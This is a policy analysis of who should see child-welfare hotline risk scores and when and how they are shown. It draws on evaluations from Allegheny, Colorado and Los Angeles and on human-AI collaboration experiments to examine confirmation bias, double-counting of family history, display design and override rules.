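Investigators who see a family's score may find what they expect. Many homes contain evidence that could be read either way, such as a bruise with a plausible explanation or a nearly empty fridge two days before payday. An investigator may see the fridge as a sign of neglect if she knows the family scored 19, but as part of an ordinary week if she knows it scored 2. Dare and Gambrill call confirmation bias, the habit of noticing what supports an existing belief, one of the most obvious dangers of labelling families. They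 recommend training against it, but withholding the score is more reliable than asking people to ignore it.

Investigators may also count the same facts twice. Suppose that one family in ten like this one is maltreating a child, which is odds of 1 to 9, and that a long history of reports triples the odds. An investigator who reads the history should think:

(1 ÷ 9) × 3 = 3 ÷ 9, a chance of 25 percent

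The investigator then sees a high score and takes it as further evidence. But the score is high because of the same history, so this multiplies by three again:

(3 ÷ 9) × 3 = 9 ÷ 9, a chance of 50 percent

An error in a family's recorded history can also affect the screening decision twice, through the score and through the file. The county admits that its software sometimes fails to link two identity numbers belonging to one person, so the score can omit everything filed under the second number. The screener then sees a low score and may also see an incomplete file. If a grandmother later tells the investigator about an earlier removal, a blinded investigator has a chance to correct the mistake, but one who has seen the low score has a reason to doubt her.

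When investigators see the score, agencies also lose one of their few independent checks on screening. Suppose a county investigates 1,000 families with high scores and 1,000 with low scores, without showing investigators the scores. It then shows them the scores, and they investigate the same kinds of families in the same conditions. They find no new evidence, but they interpret doubtful cases in line with the score.

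| | Maltreatment confirmed, high-score families | Maltreatment confirmed, low-score families | Gap | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigators blinded | 30% | 15% | 15 points | 0.61 |
| Investigators see the score | 36% | 12% | 24 points | 0.66 |

The tool now looks more accurate, although the families and the model haven't changed. High-score families used to be twice as likely as low-score families to have a confirmed finding, and now they are three times as likely. The ratio rose because 60 more high-score families have a finding against them and 30 low-score families no longer have one. Some of the children in those 30 families may be in danger.

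The damage lasts if the county retrains its model on these results. In a logistic regression with one item for "high-score family", the weight on that item is the logarithm of the ratio between the two groups' odds:

blinded: ln[(0.30 ÷ 0.70) ÷ (0.15 ÷ 0.85)] ≈ 0.89

score visible: ln[(0.36 ÷ 0.64) ÷ (0.12 ÷ 0.88)] ≈ 1.42

The weight grows by 60 percent. The new model will rate similar families as even riskier, and investigators who see its scores will have more reason to expect trouble. The same loop can affect models that predict removal, one step later, because an investigator's findings help determine whether the agency asks a judge to remove the child.

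In real data, the cause of the rise would be harder to identify. Confirmations among high-score families would also have risen from 30 to 36 percent if the score had led investigators to search harder and find abuse they used to miss. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers need records that investigators don't write, such as records of hospital visits.

### What Allegheny's evaluation gained from blinding

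Allegheny's 2019 evaluation shows how an agency can use investigators who don't see the score to check screeners' decisions. In *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool*, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019) compared about 31,000 children reported before the tool's launch with about 34,000 reported after it, to see whether screeners were choosing more suitable families to investigate. They counted a decision to investigate as accurate if the investigator then opened a case, or if the investigation ended without a case but someone reported the child again within two months.

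The share of accurate decisions rose. The county argues that this reflects a real change in which families screeners sent forward, because investigators did not see the scores. If investigators had seen them, the rise would have meant little, since they could have opened more cases simply because the scores were high.

That argument holds for the score, but blinding could not protect the comparison from other changes. At the same time, the county lowered the age below which a child's household required a short field visit from seven to four, so screeners had different information about families with children between those ages. Investigators presumably also knew that the county had adopted a tool. If they believed that it picked out the right families, they might have opened more cases overall without knowing anyone's score. An agency can guard against this by hiding the score from screeners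 too in a random share of cases, as the Colorado trial did, and not telling investigators which cases those are. Investigators' beliefs about the tool then apply equally to both groups.

### The case for telling investigators

Blinding investigators to the score means they visit families without a summary that the agency has already paid for. Case files can run to hundreds of entries, and an investigator with several new cases may not read them all. One who misses a pattern of earlier reports may accept a reassuring explanation that the family has given three times before, or may not know to ask about a child who lives elsewhere. Investigators need a consistent way to weigh a long history as much as screeners do.

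Fairness is another reason to show investigators the score. An earlier study by Baron and colleagues, cited in the Eiermann study described below, estimated that investigators' decisions account for 81 percent of the unwarranted racial disparity in foster-care placements, and screening for the other 19 percent. If scores make decisions more even-handed, as the small numbers from Colorado tentatively suggest, an agency that shows them only to hotline screeners leaves most of the disparity unaddressed.

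Investigators can get much of what they need from the facts of a case, without the score. A one-page history that lists earlier reports, past findings, people who have lived in the home and any threats to staff prepares an investigator better than a score does, because a score doesn't show whom to interview or what to look for. The history won't keep the investigator entirely neutral, since a long list suggests a high score, but the investigator can check each item with the family. The investigator loses the model's weighting of those items, and nobody has measured how much that weighting would help at this stage.

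### Los Angeles: alerting the investigator's supervisor

Los Angeles County tried a compromise. The *Risk Stratification Methodology Report* (2022) from the county's Department of Children and Family Services describes offices where heavy workloads make mistakes more likely and more serious, and where supervisors need help managing open investigations. GCN, a trade publication for government technology staff, reported that inexperienced social workers there often handled emergencies without enough support. A 2019 audit found that supervisors could have caught errors in workers' assessments but often finished their reviews long after the workers had decided whether the children were safe.

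The tool weighs more than 300 factors and alerts the supervisor at the start of an investigation that looks high-risk. The supervisor can then find services for the family early, check the assessment while it still matters, or spend more time with a new worker. The tool went live in August 2021 in the Belvedere, Lancaster and Santa Fe Springs offices.

The hotline tools don't offer this use, and it fits the audit's complaint well. But it only partly protects the investigator's judgement. A supervisor who asks about one family every day tells the investigator a good deal about its score, and may also influence the finding. The county therefore could not treat findings from these offices as an independent check on its model.

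According to GCN, the department reported more referrals to community services, fewer repeat reports and fewer missed assessments. These claims come from the agency's own pilot in three offices, with no comparison group described, and they deserve little weight until someone tests them. Even if they are right, the score may not have caused the changes. Supervisors had been reviewing cases too late, so any alert that made them look earlier might have helped. The county could test this by also sending early alerts for a random selection of lower-risk investigations and comparing those with similar investigations that received none.

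### Scores during investigations in 121 counties

*Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact Among US Children* (Eiermann, 2024) is the largest study of scores at this stage. It covers more than a million investigations in 121 counties in eight states, which adopted their tools between 2016 and 2019. None of these counties used a score for screening, so a score can't have changed the investigations' findings by altering which families investigators visited.

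In 116 of the counties, the tool was Eckerd Rapid Safety Feedback, which estimates the chance that officials will again confirm maltreatment of the child within 12 months. A score above 50 percent usually leads to two reviews. The caseworker goes back over the information from the home visits and can ask for more, and a supervisor reads the file independently. The two may then confer before reaching a finding.

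Eiermann matched each investigation from the year after adoption with similar ones from the year before, in the same county and with a child of the same race, gender, type of allegation and history of maltreatment. Confirmed findings fell by 0.8 percentage points. Nationally about one investigation in five ends in a confirmed finding, so this is a relative fall of about 4 percent. The change depended on the child:

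| Group | Change in confirmed findings (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All children | −0.8 |
| White children | −0.5 (could be chance) |
| Black children | −0.8 |
| Hispanic children | −1.2 |
| Second-lowest tenth by risk | −1.3 |
| Highest tenth by risk | +2.1 |

Confirmations rose for the riskiest children and fell near the bottom of the scale, as in the invented county. The additional reviews may have uncovered maltreatment that caseworkers used to miss, or caseworkers may have interpreted doubtful evidence to fit the flag. The study can't separate these explanations, because a flag brings both a warning and an additional review. An agency couldn't settle the question by checking the tool's later predictions either, because the tool predicts confirmed findings and the people who make those findings see the flags.

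Repeat findings rose by 1.3 percentage points, though they should eventually have fallen if the closer look had protected children. Eiermann advises caution about attributing the rise to the tools, because a test with a false adoption date cast doubt on that reading. Still, no version of the analysis showed a reduction.

The results by risk are also less secure than those for all children. The software companies' scores were not available, so Eiermann built substitute scores from each child's age, gender and history. The riskiest tenth by that measure won't be exactly the children the tools flagged. The changes in the ten risk groups average to a rise of about 0.3 points, whereas the result for all children is a fall of 0.8 points. Some mismatch is expected because Eiermann matched each group separately, but the change of sign is surprising. The study also doesn't compare these counties with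 ones that never adopted a tool, so some of the change could reflect trends unrelated to the scores.

These findings show that hundreds of agencies gave up an independent check without learning whether children became safer. By Eiermann's count, 335 counties had scores available during investigations at some point, most of them too small to appear in the data. The findings don't show that investigators should never see a score.

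### Quality reviewers

Quality reviewers reread old decisions to find mistakes, and the score helps them choose files efficiently. A closed report with a score of 20 is more worth rereading than one with a score of 4. According to the 2018 FAQ, Allegheny County keeps old scores for this purpose, and its child welfare leaders review monthly reports on the tool's performance.

The score can also bias the person reviewing the decision. A reviewer who knows that the team closed a report with a score of 20 will be inclined to call the decision an error, even if the allegation was that a child came to school without a coat. To avoid this, the agency can have one person use the scores to choose, say, 40 closed reports from the top of the scale and 40 from the bottom. A second person reads all 80 in random order, without seeing the scores, and records whether each report should have gone forward.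 The agency matches these answers to the scores only afterward. Including low-scoring reports keeps the reader from assuming that every case is dangerous, and lets the agency check whether screeners are closing serious reports about families with short histories.

### Agency lawyers and judges

The agency's lawyer has to prove in court what happened in a particular family, and a forecast based on old records doesn't prove that. The lawyer might want the score to help decide which removals to pursue, but it would mostly tempt them to press a weak case because the number was high. It would also give the agency's side information that the other side lacks, since families and their lawyers in Allegheny aren't allowed to know the scores, according to AP. If the agency's lawyer sees the score, the parents' lawyer has a strong claim to see it too, and then the judge is likely to hear about it.

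Judges in criminal courts see risk scores because the scores inform a decision those judges make, whether to release a defendant. Hotline scores inform a decision that family court judges don't make. The hotline models also predict removal, which family court judges do decide, so a judge who consulted a score would be looking up how often judges had removed children with similar records. Allegheny defends predicting removal partly by arguing that judges decide placements, with lawyers on all sides, which makes the outcome "reasonably independent" of the agency. That argument would fail if the judges could see the score.

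There is some evidence that risk scores can sway lawyers and judges. In *Child welfare predictive risk models and legal decision making*, Trail (2024) recruited about 250 lawyers, judges and law students with experience of child welfare or juvenile law. They read about two children from disputed cases in Texas, a ten-year-old with possible medical neglect and a five-year-old with possible neglect. Acting as the judge, they rated on a six-point scale whether the state should remove the child, place the child in a foster home and leave the child with the family. They then saw a randomly chosen low, medium or high score and answered again. High scores consistently changed their answers in both cases, while medium and low scores did so less consistently.

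Because the scores were assigned at random, it is fairly certain that the number itself mattered, but the size of its effect in a courtroom is less certain. Every participant saw a score, and the repeated questions began by reminding them of it, which came close to inviting them to reconsider. The text also described the algorithm as 90 percent accurate, while Allegheny reported an AUC of 0.70 for its first version, a different measure, but a much less impressive figure. A real judge would also hear witnesses, and a parent's lawyer would attack the score. Even so, the experiment gives an agency no reason to think that judges would disregard a hotline score. Trail points out that a score could reach court through a party's demand for evidence even if the agency never meant to use it there.

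### How a withheld score gets out

It is hard to keep investigators from seeing the score, most obviously because it can appear in the written record. Teams in the Colorado trial usually put the score in their notes. Grimon and Mills heard of no investigator who read it there, but a log of who opened the notes would be stronger evidence. An agency should store the score in a separate field that investigators' accounts can't open, tell teams to leave it out of free text, and search the notes for it every few months.

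Staff can also bring their knowledge of a score into the investigation. In a small office, the supervisor who approves the screening decision in the morning may approve the investigator's findings three weeks later. In a larger office, a worker who has seen the score may talk to colleagues about the family. The Douglas County worker who messaged colleagues about a child's open case after seeing a score of 20 could have made the case sound urgent without mentioning the number. If one person must do both jobs, the agency can at least record this and exclude those cases when it uses investigators' findings to judge the tool.

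A county that hides the hotline score from investigators can also undo that protection by buying another tool that shows them a score calculated from the same records. The handout by Safe and Stable Futures describes the Colorado counties as using models for assessments, in-home services and foster care as well as for the hotline. A promotional handout is poor evidence of what investigators see, but outsiders should ask whether investigators in those counties see a score from another model.

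No access rule can stop the last kind of leak, because the decision to investigate reveals something about the score. Suppose that one in five reports with a mild allegation has a high score, and that screeners send 60 percent of those and 15 percent of the others to investigators. Out of 1,000 such reports, investigators receive 120 with high scores and 120 with low ones. An investigator who guesses that a mild allegation had a high score will therefore be right half the time, although only a fifth of such reports have high scores. If the agency sets a default that raises the referral rate for high scores from 60 to 90 percent, the guess will be right 60 percent of the time.

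Some of this would happen without a tool, since screeners have always sent mild reports forward when the family's history worried them. It also does less harm than seeing the number, because the investigator can't tell a 16 from a 20 and may not think about the score at all. In the invented county with 1,000 families in each group, investigators who learned the score in a quarter of their cases would confirm maltreatment in about 31.5 percent of high-score families and 14.3 percent of low-score ones. The gap would be about 17 points, compared with 15 under perfect blinding and 24 with none. So imperfect blinding is still worth having, as long as the agency finds out roughly how often investigators learn the score. It can ask them, after they have recorded their findings, whether they knew the score and how they learned it.

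## Choosing when and how the score is shown

Once an agency has decided who sees the score, it must choose when to show it, in what form, with what other information, and whether to show one for every case. The field trials of hotline scores tested none of these choices, because they compared having a score with not having one. Most of the evidence comes from experiments with radiologists and fact-checkers, whose work only partly resembles a screener's.

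### Before or after a first judgement

Before its tool went live, Douglas County considered whether to show teams the score before or after their discussion. According to Vaithianathan and colleagues, showing it first might save time and reduce confirmation bias, while showing it afterward might make teams think more critically. Some people worried that a team that saw a high score first would order an investigation without further thought.

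In a four-week pilot, the county showed teams the score at the start of the discussion in the first weeks, and only after a preliminary decision in the later ones. It then chose the second order. The pilot couldn't show which order led to better decisions, because the county hadn't assigned the orders at random and teams always started with the score when the tool was newest to them.

In the other Colorado county, a worker read out the score after the team had heard the allegation and before it deliberated. Children there went on to have fewer hospital visits of the kinds that suggest maltreatment, whereas Douglas teams hardly ever reversed a decision. Neither county varied when the score was shown, so these results don't establish that timing made the difference. The counties also differed in wealth, in their models and in how long staff had used the tool when researchers observed them.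 A count of reversals would also miss any influence on teams that see the score before they deliberate. To test the effect of timing, a county would have to randomise by household, within one office, when teams see the score.

*Who Goes First?* (2022), an early experiment on timing, compared veterinary radiologists who had to record a provisional answer before seeing an AI's findings with others who saw the findings from the start. Those who answered first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and took no longer to complete the task. The experiment had only 19 participants, so it is weak evidence of how large this effect would be elsewhere.

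The argument for having reviewers make a judgement before they see the score is stronger when they have information the score doesn't use. In *Does AI Crowd Out Context?*, radiologists assessed chest X-rays with and without AI predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history, which the AI had not used. Without the AI, the history brought their answers closer to a fully informed benchmark, especially in the cases where it was most valuable. When they also saw the AI's prediction, the history moved their answers further from the benchmark in those same cases. It is rational to rely less on other evidence when a good prediction is available, but that doesn't easily explain why the answers got worse.

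At a hotline, the call corresponds to the clinical history. The experiment varied what the radiologists saw but not the order in which they saw it, so it identifies a danger but does not prove that making a judgement first prevents it. Still, screeners can quickly write down their judgement of the call before they see the score, which gives the agency a record of their initial view.

### Counting the family's history once

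A first judgement adds most to the score when it rests on different evidence. Bayes' rule shows how to combine the two. It uses odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

odds after the call = odds given by the score × likelihood ratio of the call

The likelihood ratio compares how often such a call concerns a child whom the county later removes with how often it concerns another child with the same score. In the trial county, a child with a score of 15 had a 14 percent chance of removal. If the caller describes something three times as common among the children later removed, the screener should think:

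(0.14 ÷ 0.86) × 3 ≈ 0.49, a chance of 33 percent

Now assume that the average reported child has a 5 percent chance of removal (an invented figure). The family's records have then already roughly tripled the odds, and the score of 15 includes that increase. A screener who reads the long file and raises the estimate by the same factor again counts the history twice, as an investigator who sees the score might:

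0.49 × 3.1 ≈ 1.5, a chance of 60 percent

With a low score, the same mistake hides danger:

| | Score alone | Score and call | History counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of 15, likelihood ratio of 3 | 14% | 33% | 60% |
| Score of 1, likelihood ratio of 20 | 0.5% | 9% | 1% |

In the second row, a grave allegation should raise the estimate to 9 percent. A screener who is reassured by the nearly empty file, and then again by the low score, ends up at 1 percent. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) calls this mistake correlation neglect, which means that people treat a computed recommendation as independent of their own information although the two share evidence.

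Hotline teams can look up nearly everything that goes into the score. Douglas teams read the family's history, then the new report, and opened the score only after discussing both, so their first judgement already took the history into account. A team that had weighed the history well had good reason to keep its decision after seeing the score, so some of the indifference that Eiermann and colleagues recorded may have been sound. An agency that wants two separate opinions could ask the team to judge the allegation before anyone opens the file, and then show the score and the history together. The team would use the score to judge the overall weight of the history, and the file to check details and correct errors.

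Trained professionals find it hard to combine a prediction with their own information. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) studied how 227 radiologists used AI predictions when reading chest X-rays. On average, the predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance, but information about the patient that the AI lacked did. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information. Training people to trust the tool more would correct the underweighting but could make the second error worse.

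*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) analysed the same data separately and also found that the radiologists gave the AI too little weight. This may not hold in real clinics. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) followed radiologists diagnosing blood clots in the lungs and found that their disagreement with the AI fell sharply at first and then levelled off. The fall alone doesn't establish whether they had learned when the AI was right or had started to defer to it.

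### Number, probability or colour

The Douglas screen showed the score on a dial, next to a chart of the predicted removal rate at every score. Teams there, like those in the other Colorado county, talked only about the score. Eiermann and colleagues suggest this was because the single number was the most prominent thing on the screen and because the removal rates differed little in the middle of the scale.

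This habit makes scores easy to misread. A score of 20 meant a 35 percent chance of removal in Douglas County and 48 percent in the trial county, so it would mislead a worker who moved between them. The habit also helps explain why a Douglas team mistook an 8 for a middling score. A screen could instead lead with a sentence such as "about 14 in 100 children with this score were later removed from home", and show the average for all reported children beside it. Without the average, 14 in 100 might sound low, even in a county where it is nearly three times the usual rate. The Colorado trials didn't test this wording, but it addresses a mistake that researchers have seen teams make.

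The screen should also identify whose score it is showing. Grimon and Mills report that the trial county's screen listed every child's score but displayed the highest most prominently. A team discussing a four-year-old might therefore be looking at a teenage brother's score. Scores within a household are usually similar, so the mix-up seldom matters much, but a team can't tell when it does unless the screen names the child.

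Colour can also affect how teams interpret a score. In the western county that Haim and Vaithianathan studied, the screen showed the 1-to-20 score with a colour from green to red and a label from "very low" to "very high". A 14 was yellow and a 15 orange, although the two carry almost the same risk. The county deliberately did not tell teams what to do for each colour, but a team could easily take red as an instruction to investigate.

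The comparison at the four colour boundaries gave these results:

| Step | Change in the investigation rate |
|---|---|
| Very low to low | Fell, unexpectedly |
| Low to medium | None detected |
| Medium to high | None detected |
| High to very high (orange to red) | Rose |

The step to red also raised the share of reports sent to the formal investigation track. Teams may have ignored most of the colours but taken red as advice, which would fit Albright's finding that a recommendation can change judges' decisions without giving them new information. But the rise could be a fluke, given the weaknesses of this comparison. An agency can check this by running the same comparison on reports that teams decided without the tool. If the investigation rate jumps at the same point there, the colour didn't cause the rise.

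If reviewers treat a red label as advice, whoever sets the boundary of the red band is making policy. After the launch, about 17 percent of the children in the county's session records fell in that band. Lowering the boundary by one point would put a red label on more families, even though their risk had not changed.

A coarser display need not lose much information. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), people online judged whether statements were true or false, with help from an AI's estimate of the probability that each was true. They did about as well when the estimate had only three levels, like a traffic light, as when they saw the exact probability. The researchers expressed all three levels as probabilities to avoid any effect of wording or colour, so the experiment doesn't show that colours are harmless.

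The researchers also describe an experiment by Dreyfuss and Hoong in which people did better with a yes-or-no recommendation than with the full probability. In that experiment, the AI had all the information the people had. But screeners also know what the caller said. To combine that with the evidence from the records, they need to know how strong that evidence is, so a bare "investigate" isn't enough.

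### Reasons, uncertainty and omissions

When reviewers aren't given the reasons for a score, they guess at them. Some Douglas teams made a game of guessing the score before opening it, and when it surprised them, they speculated about the cause. They suspected that parents' drinking, allegations of sexual abuse and a past death in the family strongly affected the score. One team decided that a score was too high because it reflected old allegations against a biological parent, although the child was temporarily living with a new step-parent. The team may have been right, but it had no way to check.

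A list of the items that raised or lowered the score would have helped. The trial county planned explanations that included such a list but never tested them. According to the AEA RCT Registry, the explanations would also have let teams change an item to see how the score responded.

Such lists also need careful wording. When several records carry almost the same information, the lasso may keep one and drop the rest. A family's shelter stay might appear as a reason while its benefit claims do not, because the two usually go together. The list shows how the formula calculated the score, so a team that reads it as a list of causes of harm will misunderstand the family.

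Experiments in medicine suggest that explanations make advice more persuasive, even when the advice is wrong. Applied Radiology's *Study Says Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* describes an experiment in which physicians received AI advice about chest X-rays. Some saw a local explanation, which points to the features of the X-ray that the advice was based on. Others saw a global explanation, which describes how the system works in general.

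| | Accuracy with local explanation | Accuracy with global explanation |
|---|---|---|
| AI advice correct | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| AI advice wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

Local explanations raised accuracy by 7.5 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 2.5 points when it was wrong. On these figures, they improve overall accuracy as long as the AI is right more than a quarter of the time. The larger problem, shown in the bottom row, is that physicians who received wrong advice gave the correct diagnosis only about a quarter of the time with either kind of explanation. Without knowing how they would have done unaided, it is hard to say how many of their errors the advice caused. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports breast imaging research that raises the same concern about persuasive errors, though less experienced readers also benefited more from explanations.

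When a hotline shows the reasons for a score, the safest ones are facts the team can verify, such as "three reports since 2023, all naming the father". The team can check whether the father still lives in the home. A bar chart of abstract factors gives the team nothing to check and may make the score look more authoritative.

Uncertainty is harder to display well. The obvious choice, a margin of error around the probability, would mislead. The trial county's model drew on about 500,000 past child-reports, which makes roughly 25,000 for each of the twenty scores. With that many cases, the margin around 14 percent is:

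1.96 × √(0.14 × 0.86 ÷ 25,000) ≈ 0.4 percentage points

A screen that showed "14 percent, plus or minus 0.4" would make the prediction for an individual child look more precise than it is. The margin only describes how precisely the developers measured the average for past children with that score. It doesn't account for missing records or changes in how the county operates.

It is more useful to flag thin records. A family can score 1 because it has years of uneventful records or because it moved to the state last month. Douglas workers sometimes attributed a surprisingly low score to a lack of history, but a line such as "this score rests on very few records" would help teams that don't notice. A clear message when no score exists would also help, because Douglas teams speculated about the likely scores of reports that had arrived after hours and had none.

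The screen should also state what the score leaves out. Douglas County's three-hour training session left some workers unsure of this, but a short fixed line next to the score, such as "does not include today's allegation or criminal records", would reach everyone. The line carries a risk, because Douglas teams often explained away unwelcome scores by pointing to something the model had missed. A specific list makes that harder to do carelessly than a general warning that the score is incomplete, because a team that believes the score leaves out information about the stepfather can check the list.

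### Showing the score only in some cases

Some Douglas workers found scores in the middle of the scale useless, and an agency might think of hiding them. The fact-checking experiment was designed to answer questions of this kind. The researchers first measured V(x), the probability that a person judges a statement correctly after seeing that the AI puts the chance of its being true at x. If the AI decided alone, it would be right with this probability:

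accuracy of the AI alone = x or 1 − x, whichever is larger

When the AI was confident, with its estimate close to 0 or 1, people did worse than the AI alone because they gave too much weight to their own impressions. When the AI was unsure, its estimate added little to what people already thought. The best design let the AI decide the confident cases and gave people the rest, together with the AI's estimate, though withholding the estimate made almost no difference.

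In *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2024) then tested five designs in a second round, for which they had planned to recruit 2,000 people. Each design's accuracy came within 1.6 percentage points of the prediction from the first round. When people had to make every decision, showing them the AI's estimate each time worked best, and clearly better than never showing it.

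These results do not support hiding the middle scores. V(x) was convex, which means that people were more accurate on average when they saw estimates of 30 and 70 percent separately than they would have been with one blended estimate of 50. Hiding the middle of a scale blends cases in the same way. If a team knows that its screen shows only scores of 1 to 5 and 16 to 20, it can infer that a blank means 6 to 15, but it cannot tell a 6 from a 15. If the middle scores seem vague, the remedy is to show the probability.

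People may stop thinking once they have seen a score, which is one reason to hide it. Participants in the experiment did put in less effort when the AI was confident, but the benefit of the information outweighed that loss. Hiding the recommendation in selected cases would also have gained little in Dane County.

The researchers' other recommendation, to let the AI decide when it is confident, has support in medicine. Agarwal and colleagues concluded from the radiology experiment that, unless radiologists can correct their errors, most cases should go to either a radiologist or the AI, and few to a radiologist with AI help. Eric Topol and Pranav Rajpurkar also called for a clear separation of roles in an editorial announced by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025). In one arrangement they propose, according to AuntMinnie's *Informatics leaders propose AI model integration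 framework*, the AI prepares the context from a patient's records before the radiologist interprets the image, much as a hotline score condenses the family's file before a team considers the call.

Letting the model decide cases where its prediction is confident, and leaving the rest to people, would work poorly for a hotline even where the law allowed it. In the trial county, a child with the highest score still has a 52 percent chance of staying at home, so the model never predicts removal with confidence. Its predictions are confident only at the bottom of the scale, where almost no child is expected to be removed. If the model decided those cases, the hotline would close reports without anyone considering the call, no matter how serious the allegation.

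People also add less accuracy to fact-checking now that AI has improved. The participants worked with GPT-4o, a leading model in mid-2024. When the researchers repeated their calculations for GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model of 2026, the best division of work between people and the AI was barely more accurate than letting the AI decide everything. A better model based on the same old records would not produce this result at a hotline, because it would still lack the information from the call.

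A better reason to withhold a score is that it is probably wrong. If the software finds two identity numbers that may belong to one parent, or a database fails to respond, the screen can show a warning instead of the score until someone fixes the problem. The team then knows it has to weigh the family's history itself.

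## Setting the rules for disagreeing with the score

Depending on the rules, a screener who disagrees with a score may not have to do anything, or may have to write an explanation or persuade a supervisor. These rules can change decisions even if the score, the screen and the staff stay the same. The table lists the rules from weakest to strongest.

| Rule | What an official must do to disagree | Example |
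|---|---|---|
| Score for information only | Nothing | Colorado hotline teams |
| Default with free override | Change the preselected answer | Allegheny County's low-risk reports |
| Written reasons | Explain the decision on the record | The UK Home Office's immigration tool |
| Supervisor's approval | Persuade a second person | Allegheny County's high-risk reports |
| Mandatory action | Disagreement is not allowed | Spanish police, who can't lower a computed risk level |

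Agencies often combine these rules. Allegheny requires both a written justification and a supervisor's approval before anyone closes a high-risk report. Pennsylvania also makes an investigation mandatory for every report of abuse or severe neglect, regardless of the score.

### Allegheny County's two defaults

Allegheny's tool began in 2016 with one default, the "mandatory screen-in" at a removal score of 18. Allegheny County DHS's *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) explains that the county chose this threshold to capture as many children as possible who were at heightened risk of fatal or near-fatal injuries from abuse. In November 2018, a second version of the tool renamed this default the "high-risk protocol" and added a "low-risk protocol" that closes reports.

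| Period | Default to investigate | Default to close |
|---|---|---|
| August 2016 to November 2018 | Score of 18 or more | None |
| November 2018 to October 2019 | Score of 18 or more, and at least one child under 16 | Score of 10 or less, and every child 12 or older |
| October 2019 to at least April 2024 | Score of 18 or more, and at least one child under 16 | Score of 12 or less, and every child 7 or older |

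Published descriptions differ slightly on the first low-risk limit. A footnote in *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protective Services* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2022) puts it below 10, while the county puts it below 11.

When either protocol applies, the screener sees the protocol's name instead of a number. A supervisor deciding whether to close a high-risk report therefore can't tell from the screen whether the score was 18 or 20, although the predicted chance of removal typically rises steeply at that end of the scale.

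The rules make it harder to close a high-risk report than to investigate a low-risk one. A supervisor who wants to close a high-risk report must override the default and justify this in writing. Staff who want to investigate a low-risk report must also change the default, but according to Rittenhouse and colleagues, they don't need a supervisor's approval. The low-risk default also started small, since the developers expected it to cover only 4 percent of reports.

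The thresholds in the last row come from the April 2024 review by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services. The county's public page on the tool gives no thresholds or override rates, so it doesn't show whether the rules have changed since then.

### How often supervisors override the defaults

In the tool's first full year, Allegheny investigated 63 percent of the reports it had labelled mandatory. From December 2016 to November 2018, the share was 61 percent, so supervisors overrode the default in 39 percent of cases. The 2024 review doesn't explain why an early study it cites put overrides lower, at about a quarter. The 39 percent figure is safer to use because it covers two full years. According to the review, supervisors still override both defaults "regularly", but it gives no current rate.

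The Allegheny County DHS figures for the first version of the tool show how the investigation rate varied with the score:

| Score category | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Mandatory | 61% |
| High | 47% |
| Medium | 42% |
| Low | 31% |
| No score | 23% |

The default may not have caused the 14-point step from "high" to "mandatory", because the mandatory reports also carried more risk. Before any tool existed, screeners closed the reports of only one in four children who would have scored high enough for the default, according to records the developers studied. That figure covers different cases, so it doesn't prove that the default backfired, but it also doesn't suggest that the default pushed supervisors to investigate. The county concluded in 2019 that its defaults had produced "only minimal additional concurrence with the model".

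Later evidence suggests a somewhat larger effect. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2023), in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County*, compared reports from October 2019 to March 2021 with reports from before the county had any tool. The investigation rate was about 2 percentage points higher in the later period, and most of the increase came from children under the high-risk protocol. But the later period overlapped with the pandemic and other county policy changes, so the researchers could not isolate the tool's effect.

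Rittenhouse and colleagues' findings also suggest that the default had an effect. Across all scores, the tool had no detectable effect on the gap in investigation rates between reports involving Black children and those involving white children. At scores of 19 and 20, where the default usually applied, the gap fell by 9.6 percentage points, from 9.8 to almost zero. The county appears to have closed the gap partly by investigating more white families with very high scores. The default is a plausible cause, but a very high score might have the same effect without a default. To separate these effects, researchers could compare reports at the same score with and without a child under 16, although the allegations would also differ.

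According to the county, supervisors often override its high-risk default because many of the children are older and the allegations don't seem like abuse or neglect to the screening staff. The model gives these children high scores because of their long histories with child protection and other services, and hospital records confirm that they face a higher risk of serious injury, including self-inflicted injury. The county considered a stronger rule, but it also asked whether other services could help these teenagers more than a child-protection investigation. If supervisors keep overriding a default for one kind of case, the agency may be offering the wrong response to it, in which case a stricter rule would only produce more investigations that don't help.

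### What an override costs

Suppose that at an invented hotline a needless investigation costs 1, and a missed case, where the screener closes a report on a family that needed help, costs 4. Let q be the chance that the family needs help. Closing the report then has an expected cost of 4q, and investigating it has an expected cost of 1 − q. The screener should close the report when:

4q < 1 − q, which means q < 0.20

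Now the agency sets a default to investigate, and overriding it costs the screener 0.3 in effort and blame. The screener will close the report only when:

4q + 0.3 < 1 − q, which means q < 0.14

Reports with a q between 0.14 and 0.20 now go to an investigator only because of the rule. At a q of 0.17, the expected loss is 0.83 from investigating and 0.68 from closing, so the rule adds 0.15 per report. Over 100 such reports, the added loss equals that of 15 needless investigations.

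A default to close has the opposite effect. If the screener incurs a penalty of 0.3 for investigating, the cut-off rises to 0.26, and families with a q between 0.20 and 0.26 are not investigated even though an investigation would have been worthwhile.

The agency can remove the tilt by requiring reasons for both choices. If each choice costs the screener 0.3, the cost cancels out:

4q + 0.3 < 1 − q + 0.3, which means q < 0.20

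Asking for reasons both ways works only if it makes both choices equally burdensome. Two equally long forms take the same effort, but the blame may still fall mostly on the screener who closes a report. If writing made up 0.1 of the original burden and blame made up 0.2, the 0.2 remains and the cut-off rises only to 0.16. The agency also has to spend staff time on the additional writing for every report.

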